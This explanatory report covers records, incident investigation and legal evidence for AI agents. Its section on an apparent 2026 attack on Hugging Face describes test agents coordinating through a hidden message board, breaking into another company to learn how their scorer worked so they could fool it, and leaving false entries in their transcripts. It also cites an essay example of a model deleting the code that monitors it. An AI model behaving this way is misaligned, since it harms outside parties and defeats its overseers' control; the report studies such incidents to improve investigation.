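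People also use agents for their own errands, and then need to know what the agent did in their name. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, described its work on screen, let users interrupt or take over the browser, and asked permission before consequential actions. This helps someone who is watching, but someone who comes back an hour later needs a short list of what changed in the outside world, such as messages, purchases and applications, with a way to undo any changes that can still be reversed.

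Suppose the applicant asks such an agent to find her a loan and it applies to five lenders. She needs to see the five applications and the income figure it gave each lender. The forty web pages it read can go behind a link. The list of actions should come from the record of tool calls and include attempts that failed or whose outcome is unknown, because a payment that timed out may still have gone through.

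Showing users a plan in advance has some of the same problems as explaining a decision afterwards. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use language-model agents for everyday tasks. The agents could work well when the plan was good and the user was involved, but people easily trusted bad plans that looked plausible. Asking for approval at every step may not help, since a user who has approved many harmless steps will probably approve the next one without reading it.

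The companion report on agents from the Singapore meeting (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists legibility and human oversight as principles separate from auditability. This makes sense, because a developer could keep a perfect log for auditors and still leave users with no idea what their agent is doing.

### Gaming and trade secrets

Lenders often object that applicants will exploit a detailed explanation, but some of the changes applicants make are ones the lender should want. If the man with the scorecard pays off some of his debt, he gets over the pass mark and is also more likely to repay the loan. If he moves the debt into his brother's name for a month, only his score improves. The lender can deal with that by checking the figures, which is fairer than withholding detailed explanations from everyone.

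Explaining a language-model agent's decisions might show applicants that a particular phrase in the covering letter helps. But if a phrase can turn a refusal into an approval, the agent is faulty, and withholding explanations would mainly benefit people who can pay an adviser who has already sent in hundreds of applications. The objection that explanations help people game the system is much stronger for fraud checks, where telling a fraudster which detail looked suspicious helps them with their next attempt.

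Explanations can also give away a company's method. If the scorecard lender tells the man all three single changes in the table, he learns that $7,500 of income, three years at an address and five points of debt are each worth the same number of points. The weights must therefore be in the ratio 2 to 5 to 3. Because he knows his own figures and that each change would just get him to the pass mark, he can work out who else would pass:

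$$2I + 5Y - 3D \ge 0.$$

One refusal letter has revealed the entire rule. Each letter would reveal much less about a complicated model, but *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) showed that some kinds of explanation let outsiders copy a model quickly. The lender could reveal less by describing only the one or two changes most useful to the applicant. The letter to the loan applicant reveals a 30% limit and her own figures, but nothing about the developer's model.

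The CJEU held that if a company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. An Austrian law denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR.

This procedure lets someone check an explanation against the company's records without publishing the company's method, but it is very slow. In a dispute over a €10 phone contract, CK won a decision in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her a proper explanation. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, and the case then went back to a court in Vienna, which still had to decide what the company must tell her.

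## Investigating an incident from its records

The lender owes an applicant a new decision if its agent misreads her payslips. If the agent has been misreading hundreds of people's payslips, that is an incident, and the lender and the developer need to know when the fault began, whom it affected and which of their own decisions let it happen. Investigators face the same questions when agents do something nobody asked for. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

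### The order of work

An investigator preserves the evidence, establishes a timeline, forms rival hypotheses about the cause, tests them against the records and then reports the findings. Preservation comes first because the people closest to a fault usually want to fix it, and a fix can destroy the evidence.

In the loan case, the lender should preserve the records before anyone changes the agent. It should suspend deletion of the affected traces, copy the instructions, settings and tool versions, and ask the developer, the credit bureau and the tool supplier to keep their records. An engineer could add "average all the payslips" to the agent's instructions within a minute, and the wrong refusals might stop. But if the edit overwrote the old instructions, nobody could later show which ones the agent had when it refused the applicant.

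Article 73 of the EU AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. After a serious incident with a high-risk system, the developer must investigate without delay. Under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that might affect later findings about the cause. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so the payslip fault might count if it mainly affected women back from unpaid leave. The duty will most likely take practical effect in December 2027, with the rest of the high-risk rules.

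The wording is too narrow. It restricts only investigations, but a hurried repair is more likely to destroy evidence, and the same paragraph requires the developer to take corrective action. Software, unlike a crashed aircraft, is easy to copy, so the developer should copy the faulty version before repairing the live one.

The timeline should include events that no trace contains, such as edits, updates and complaints. It also needs to show who knew about each event at the time. Suppose the lender's looks like this:

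| Date in 2028 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | The lender adds "be cautious about uneven income" to the instructions | Product team |
| 9 February | The developer updates the model | Developer, and whoever read its notice |
| 1 March | The agent recommends refusing the applicant | Loan officer |
| 20 March | A weekly report shows that refusals of people with uneven pay have doubled | Nobody, because nobody opened it |
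| 1 June | The applicant complains | Complaints staff |

The lender blames the developer's update, and the developer blames the lender's new instruction. All three payslips appear in the model's input, so the investigator can rule out a third explanation, that the document software lost two of them. To choose between the other two, the investigator counts how often the affordability tool received only the lowest figure across all applicants with uneven pay.

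| | Old model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 2% | 4% |
| New instructions | 3% | 40% |

Three of these figures come from the lender's personal loans before, between and after the two changes. The 4% comes from its car loans, where the agent got the updated model but kept the old instructions. Each company was right that its own change did little harm by itself, but it should also have examined the effect of both changes together. People who want car loans may differ from other applicants, so a replay with the old instructions would be a useful check.

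Separating hypotheses this carefully matters because they call for different remedies. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape oversight, it would get round the filter, and the company would need much stronger and more expensive protection.

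In 2025, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan proposed a framework that divides the possible causes of an agent incident into three kinds, each requiring different information to investigate. The framework helps investigators avoid settling on the first plausible cause.

| Kind of factor | Examples | Information an investigator needs | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data, how the developer trained and configured the agent | Documentation, version history, access to the system | The model update and the edited instructions |
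| Contextual | The task, the tools, hidden instructions in a document | Activity logs, details of the tools and their permissions | Uneven payslips, a stranger's debt in the credit file |
| Cognitive | Missing a fact, misunderstanding a request, choosing or carrying out an action badly | The transcript, including written reasoning | Taking "be cautious" to mean "use the lowest payslip" |

The cognitive row needs the most care, because calling an error a misunderstanding only describes the agent's behaviour, in terms borrowed from human psychology. The framework is still useful because it shows investigators who have only the activity log which hypotheses they cannot settle from it. Ezell and colleagues also want developers and deployers to keep sensitive information, such as written reasoning, and give it to investigators on request, because public incident reports usually leave it out.

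### The model of aviation

Airliners carry a data recorder and a voice recorder in cases that can survive a crash. In the United States, the data recorder on a modern airliner must capture at least 88 measurements, such as altitude, airspeed and the positions of the controls, and keep the last 25 hours of data. The voice recorder captures the pilots' conversation and the sounds in the cockpit. Together they let investigators compare what the aircraft did, how the pilots used the controls and what the pilots thought was happening.

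Recorded evidence can still be lost. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the voice recorder held only two hours of sound. Nobody switched it off in time after the landing, so it recorded over the emergency. Later that year Congress required recorders that keep 25 hours.

Investigators are independent because they may have to criticise regulators. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) separated from the Department of Transportation, which regulates aviation, in the 1970s for this reason. Airlines and manufacturers send experts to help because they know their aircraft best, but the NTSB controls the evidence and writes the findings.

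Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. A pilot is more likely to admit a mistake to somebody who isn't building a case against them. Prosecutors and courts can still pursue blame separately.

AI investigators could copy the independence and the rules on preservation. Other parts of the model fit badly:

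- Everyone knows when an airliner crashes, but hundreds of wrong loan refusals can go unnoticed.
- Engineers know what each of the 88 measurements means, whereas a model's written reasoning may leave out whatever influenced it.
- An incident may involve over a thousand agents, each with a transcript longer than anyone could read in a week.
- Aviation investigators have legal powers to take the evidence, while AI investigators have mostly relied on an invitation from the company.

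AI incidents are easier to investigate than vehicle crashes in one way, because the investigator can run the system again with one condition changed.

Separating findings from blame is also riskier with AI, because the safety investigation may be the only account anyone gives. A company could use the investigation's no-blame purpose to avoid answering to a body that can impose consequences.

### The attack on Hugging Face

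OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and without open internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

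Hugging Face recognised the attack first. Its monitoring software uses language models to sort security signals, and a combination of those signals exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The staff could see what the attacker had done, but they didn't know which model was behind it.

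*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a fuller timeline that Hugging Face published later. It covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from the agents' own logs, which its staff had recovered from an outside server that the agents used as a base, and matched them with its platform's logs. The recovery was partly luck, because if the server's owner had wiped it first, Hugging Face would have had only its platform's logs.

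#### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had evidence weeks earlier, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity on 27 June, according to its technical report. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using an internal server, meant for software packages, as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

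The server failed on 4 July, and the next day responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

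The handling of the June alert was worse than a missed alert. The tool worked and the responders correctly identified the test and the message board, but their findings didn't reach anyone who would treat them as a reason to stop.

#### How OpenAI made the connection

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Another internal alert followed on 19 July, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. The next day, responders went through files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage and found Hugging Face credentials among them.

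When OpenAI passed these on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. During its own investigation, it had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

OpenAI had the credentials but didn't know that anyone had used them in an attack, while Hugging Face knew about the attack but not about OpenAI's tests. Once the companies compared records, they found the match in a few hours. That was nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems and 23 days after the June alert.

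#### Two explanations of the motive

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' written reasoning, concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

The timeline supports this independently of what the agents wrote. They worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board, and the attack began more than two days later. By then they had little reason to steal the answers. They kept going because they believed OpenAI's scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as the investigators could tell, it did not.

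Each explanation suggests a different fix. If the agents had wanted solutions, hiding the solutions better might have helped. But an estimated 30% to 40% of the test's target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Removing those tasks would deal with a contextual factor, but it wouldn't explain why the models responded to an impossible task by attacking another company, which is a question about how OpenAI trained them.

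### Six days on site

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, although OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own is 37.

OpenAI limited the investigators to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all their data dated from 7 July or later. They could study which models took part and those models' instructions, actions and reasoning. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, how the behaviour arose and whether OpenAI's remedies would work.

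The return visits changed the findings. For the first two, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it added a set of 1,196 that a simple search had linked to the message board. The investigators learned only then that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent, and that this agent had organised much of the other agents' work. An investigator who receives only the records that a company considers relevant can misunderstand even those records.

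The investigators also measured how complete their evidence was, using a method others could copy. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action behind each one in the transcripts. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps, and none gave the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. About 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries, though all those they found were small and obvious. A tamper-evident log outside the agents' reach would have given them a more reliable record to check the transcripts against.

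Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and most of the attack stopped with them. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they couldn't identify it, which leaves a serious gap in the record.

### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one million tokens, or about 750,000 words. Even if each transcript were only that long, reading all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol.

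Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. A footnote to their report, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, describes a case in which Sol or a related model failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

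The AI reviewers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. This was too much to check in full, so the investigators spot-checked what they could. They found no case of the AI reviewers lying, but doubted they would have noticed. They thought a person with enough time would have made fewer errors than the AI reviewers did.

The commercial models Hugging Face tried first refused to analyse the attack, because the log was full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

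An investigator should choose the reviewing model before an incident, preferably from a different developer than the model under investigation. People should then read a random sample of the passages it cleared. If they read 60 and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 of the cleared passages should have been flagged, since $0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$. This is good evidence that errors are not common, but the sample could easily miss the one passage that explains an attack.

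### How independent the investigation was

Readers on LessWrong praised the investigators but criticized the terms of the investigation. One called the team and the scope far too small. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite the same people next time. That reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access the NTSB has, by law if necessary. Others replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice with more data, and that their report was much better than having only OpenAI's account.

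OpenAI, which could remove any non-public information, made some redactions and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. In return, the investigators could publish a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They stated that it hadn't, except where noted in the text. Such a statement is useful because it lets readers know that something is missing without revealing what it is.

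The pressure on the investigators is harder to correct for. To their credit, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. This affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB doesn't face this pressure when it investigates Boeing, because it doesn't need the company's invitation.

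METR had published its proposals for such investigations on 28 July, the day before its staff reached their agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that independent researchers lead or closely review inquiries into the most serious incidents, and these inquiries might take weeks or months. The table compares the access METR wanted with the access the investigators got.

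| METR's proposal | At OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, and not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| See complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
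| Judge whether the planned remedies address the cause | Outside the scope |

The most important evidence the investigators lacked was the model itself. OpenAI had shut it down, encrypted it and blocked access even for its own researchers. That made sense as containment, but it meant the investigators couldn't test their explanation by giving the model a slightly different task. An agreement made in advance could let investigators run a dangerous model on an isolated computer under the company's supervision.

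On 30 September, METR published the written testimony that its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate on the incident and how to anticipate others. Each company still decides whether to let investigators in.

### When the company has the recording

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

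Cruise's cameras recorded all of this, and its staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. Cruise left the dragging out of its first written report to the federal road safety regulator. In meetings with officials, staff tried to play the full video and relied on it to show the dragging, which they did not mention aloud. A review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly.

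California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal regulator $1.5 million over its incomplete reports, and it admitted in a separate criminal case that it had filed a false report. Sending the officials a copy of the video, with a written note of what happened at each second, would probably have made a difference, but better recording wouldn't have.

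In the Australian Medicare portal case, the access took place on 18 June 2026 and the notification followed on 10 September, 84 days later. Such a delay can arise because nobody recorded the access, because nobody read the record, or because somebody knew but didn't report it. The two dates aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, so an investigator also needs the date when somebody responsible first understood what had happened. For OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack, that date was 20 July, and the public disclosure came a day later.

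### Recording, reading and disclosure

| Case | Recording | Reading | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, at OpenAI | Gaps in transcripts and no times for single actions | **Main failure:** the June and July alerts didn't stop the tests for long | Quick once OpenAI made the connection, but limited for outside investigators |
| Cruise crash | No important failure | Staff understood the video within a day | **Main failure:** regulators didn't get the full account |
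| Medicare portal | Not clear from the dates | Not clear from the dates | Late, whatever the reason |
| Loan refusals (invented) | No important failure | **Main failure:** nobody opened the weekly report | Depends on whether the lender tells the other applicants |

OpenAI's remedies aim mainly to improve how its records are read. It is extending automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning, aiming to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its detection with hindsight about this incident, and in June an alert reached people who decided to let the test run. The pausing rule therefore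 matters more than the extra monitoring, because it no longer leaves an unresolved alert to the judgement of whoever is on call.

A similar rule would not have helped in the Cruise case, because the company's staff had read the evidence correctly. The regulator needed the recording itself rather than the company's description of it.

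## Using records as evidence in court

Someone who sues a company over an AI decision usually has to prove their case from records the company holds. The refused loan applicant has three payslips, a refusal letter and perhaps a copy of her credit file, but not the figures the agent passed to the affordability tool.

Depending on the claim, the claimant may have to prove fault, meaning that the lender or the developer was careless, or a defect in the software. She must almost always also prove causation, meaning that the fault or defect led to her loss. In English and American civil courts, she usually has to show that her version is more likely than not to be true.

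Suppose the lender's log leaves out the two figures, so that the stranger's debt and the single payslip explain the refusal equally well. Each explanation then has a probability of one half, so neither is more likely than not. The applicant would lose a claim against the bureau over the debt and a claim against the developer over the misread payslips, even though one of them certainly made the mistake.

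### How courts treat missing evidence

Judges have long been suspicious of people who have evidence but don't produce it. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a London goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them in court, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality.

Modern courts can also order a party to hand over relevant documents. American courts do this broadly before trial, while many courts in continental Europe have had much narrower powers. In American federal cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge repair the harm to the other side if a party loses electronic records that it should have kept for the lawsuit and that cannot be replaced. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only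 if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

Rule 37(e) doesn't require anyone to create a record, so it doesn't penalise a lender that never logged the income figure. A lender that logs the figure and deletes it after the applicant sues risks a severe penalty.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, deals more directly with the imbalance of evidence. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, including software. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), this covers software supplied as a cloud service. A company that develops software for its own use is also a manufacturer, so a lender can't avoid liability by building its own agent. A manufacturer also can't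 use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

Under Article 9, a claimant in court proceedings can ask for the relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal" if she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which matters when the evidence is a trace with thousands of entries.

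Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but lets her rely on several presumptions:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires | The product was defective |
| The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective |
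| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulty, for example because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these, but will usually need records to do so. The directive therefore gives companies a reason to keep records.

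A company that never recorded the decisive figure could argue that it has nothing at its disposal to disclose, and so hasn't failed to disclose anything. The claimant could reply that the missing record makes proof excessively difficult, but she would still have to show that a defect was likely. That standard would help her a great deal in Germany, where judges normally have to be fully convinced of a fact. It might help her little in Ireland, where claimants ordinarily have to show only that a fact is more likely than not.

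She would do better to reply that the product broke a rule requiring it to keep logs. A recital to the directive gives this as an example of a breach that should lead a court to presume a defect. The AI Act's logging duty could therefore have more force in a damages claim than under the Act itself, at least if courts read it as requiring useful content. Otherwise, a log containing only times and error codes might be enough to avoid the presumption.

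#### Start date and national laws

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new rules. Developers update AI agents so often that the new rules will probably apply to many older agents.

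Member states had to pass their own versions of the directive by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken only first steps and five with no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), though its government said it would meet the deadline.

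The national laws are supposed to give the same level of protection, but they already differ on evidence. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed softer wording than "excessive difficulties", which might let more claimants use that presumption. German courts will be able to order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers and software providers, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If a third party refuses, the court can penalise it but can't presume a defect, because that presumption can be used only against the defendant. German courts can also have an expert examine source code or training data while the opposing party sees the results only through its lawyers.

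All this would help someone whose AI assistant had wiped her family photographs, but probably not the loan applicant. Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so an applicant who became ill after a refusal might try to claim. But Article 6 doesn't cover the refusal itself or the higher interest she pays elsewhere.

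#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have fit her case more closely. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, the directive was to set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims. It would have let courts order the developer or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, presume that their fault had caused the system's output.

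The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of that year, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). Claims outside the Product Liability Directive therefore depend on national law or on other EU rules, such as data protection. Oddly, a presumption helps a person who loses her photographs but not one who is wrongly refused a mortgage.

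Britain is considering only the first of these changes. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, began consulting on whether to treat software and AI systems as products. The Legal 500 expects its final report in late 2027.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

A court that obtains a company's records can still trust them too much. From 1999, British Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. The subpostmasters who ran them had to make up any shortfall the system showed, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015.

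English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer document to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document. Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's advice. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the prosecution now doesn't have to prove that the software worked unless someone shows that it may not have.

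A subpostmaster could hardly ever show that Horizon was at fault. If Horizon's accounts showed that a branch should have held £10,000 more than it did, the cash could have been stolen, a clerk could have typed a wrong amount, or a bug could have made the accounts wrong. The branch's figures would have looked the same in each case. The records that might have helped identify the cause included a log of known errors, which Fujitsu held. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office knew of bugs that a subpostmaster could not have noticed, but didn't disclose them to the people it was prosecuting.

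These facts came out mainly because 555 claimants sued together in *Bates v Post Office*. The Post Office at first resisted handing over the known-error log. It had also insisted for years that nobody could alter a branch's accounts from outside, but Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified in 2019 that he and his colleagues had done so. The judge found that in the older version of Horizon, Fujitsu staff could insert transactions that looked like the subpostmaster's own. He also concluded that software errors could have produced apparent shortfalls, according to Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?*. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the others in 2024.

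Writers disagree about how much the legal presumption affected the Horizon cases. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) says that apparently nobody invoked it in those cases, but that it influenced them anyway. When the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra in 2010, it called a Fujitsu engineer to vouch for the system, so the court didn't rely on the presumption alone. The lack of disclosure seems to have done at least as much harm. Defendants could have used the known-error log to challenge the presumption, and without it they would have struggled under almost any rule.

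A tamper-evident log would not have saved the subpostmasters, because it would have preserved an invented shortfall perfectly.

#### Reform so far

The presumption still stands. The government asked for evidence on it between January and April 2025. In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to bring back section 69, then withdrew it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In March they proposed and withdrew a more flexible version, which would have let a court admit computer evidence if it was unchallenged or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House his impression was that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript.

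The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee writes those rules, and its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) lists an item on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer, with rules to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admissibility. In June the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026)). The same limit would presumably apply to computer evidence. New rules could require prosecutors to disclose known faults, which would be a real improvement, but they probably couldn't abolish the presumption.

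Restoring section 69 word for word might cause new problems. The Ministry of Justice points out that it could now cover every text message. The ministry would prefer to limit reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and exclude material that a device merely captures, such as photographs. An AI agent's log is hard to classify this way because the payslip is a captured document, the $1,400 is a figure that a model produced from it, and the entry recording the tool call is partly captured and partly generated.

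Missing records can hurt people who appeal old convictions. Some subpostmasters were convicted in the 1990s, when branches used an earlier program called Capture. Arbuthnot told the Lords that nobody could expect them to have kept documents for over 25 years, as Flinders reports in *UK government risks 'perpetuating' Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*. In *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, Flinders reports that the Post Office was still opposing appeals in mid-2026, partly because it was unclear how far the prosecutions had relied on Capture evidence.

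### The Tesla crash data

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using its Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it.

The car in *Benavides v. Tesla* sent Tesla a file of video and sensor data within minutes of the crash. For years the claimants couldn't get the file, and Tesla said it didn't have the data. The claimants then hired a hacker to examine a copy of the memory from the car's Autopilot computer. He recovered the data and found evidence that the car had uploaded it. Tesla then found the file on its own servers. It blamed mistakes and denied hiding anything.

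The claimants used the data to argue that the car had detected the danger ahead but hadn't warned the driver. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury held Tesla 33% responsible. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. In February 2026 the judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

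Nobody can tell from the verdict how much the missing file influenced the jury, but the claimants recovered it only because a second copy survived in the wrecked car, outside Tesla's control. When an AI agent refuses someone a loan, the closest equivalent to that second copy is the log of the company that runs the affordability tool. The applicant could use this log only if the company stored the lender's trace identifier.

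### Which employers used the hiring tool

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the hiring platform of Workday, a business software company, and that every employer turned him down. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this. Mobley had no access to the software, but one of his rejection emails had arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case continue, and took the timing of that email as support for his claim that the process was automated.

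In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim against Workday to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Those applicants then had to be identified. Workday wanted to leave out applicants screened by HiredScore, a product it had acquired later. In July Judge Lin included them and ordered Workday to provide a list of the customers that had enabled HiredScore's AI features.

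The list shows where the tool was in use, but not why any employer rejected any applicant. Without it, most of the people affected would never learn that they might have a claim. Proving age discrimination will probably depend on results across thousands of applications, together with the applicants' ages, and employers may hold much of that data. A vendor that records which customer switched on which feature, and when, can comply with an order for such a list in an afternoon.

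### Machine-generated evidence in American courts

American courts have no general presumption like the English one. A party can authenticate a computer record by submitting a qualified person's certificate that the system produces accurate results, and the other side can challenge it. Courts would probably admit a log entry for a tool call this way, as an ordinary business record.

An AI system's conclusion is harder to deal with. If a human expert testified that the misread payslips caused the refusal, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would require the expert to have enough facts and to apply a reliable method reliably. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test when a party offers a machine's output without an expert, if Rule 702 would have covered a witness who said the same thing. It would exempt simple scientific instruments.

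In May 2025, the judges' advisory committee voted 8 to 1 to seek approval to publish the draft, with the Justice Department voting against. Public comment closed on 16 February 2026. The rule isn't in force and couldn't take effect before December 2027, because the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court would have to approve a final version and Congress would have a chance to object.

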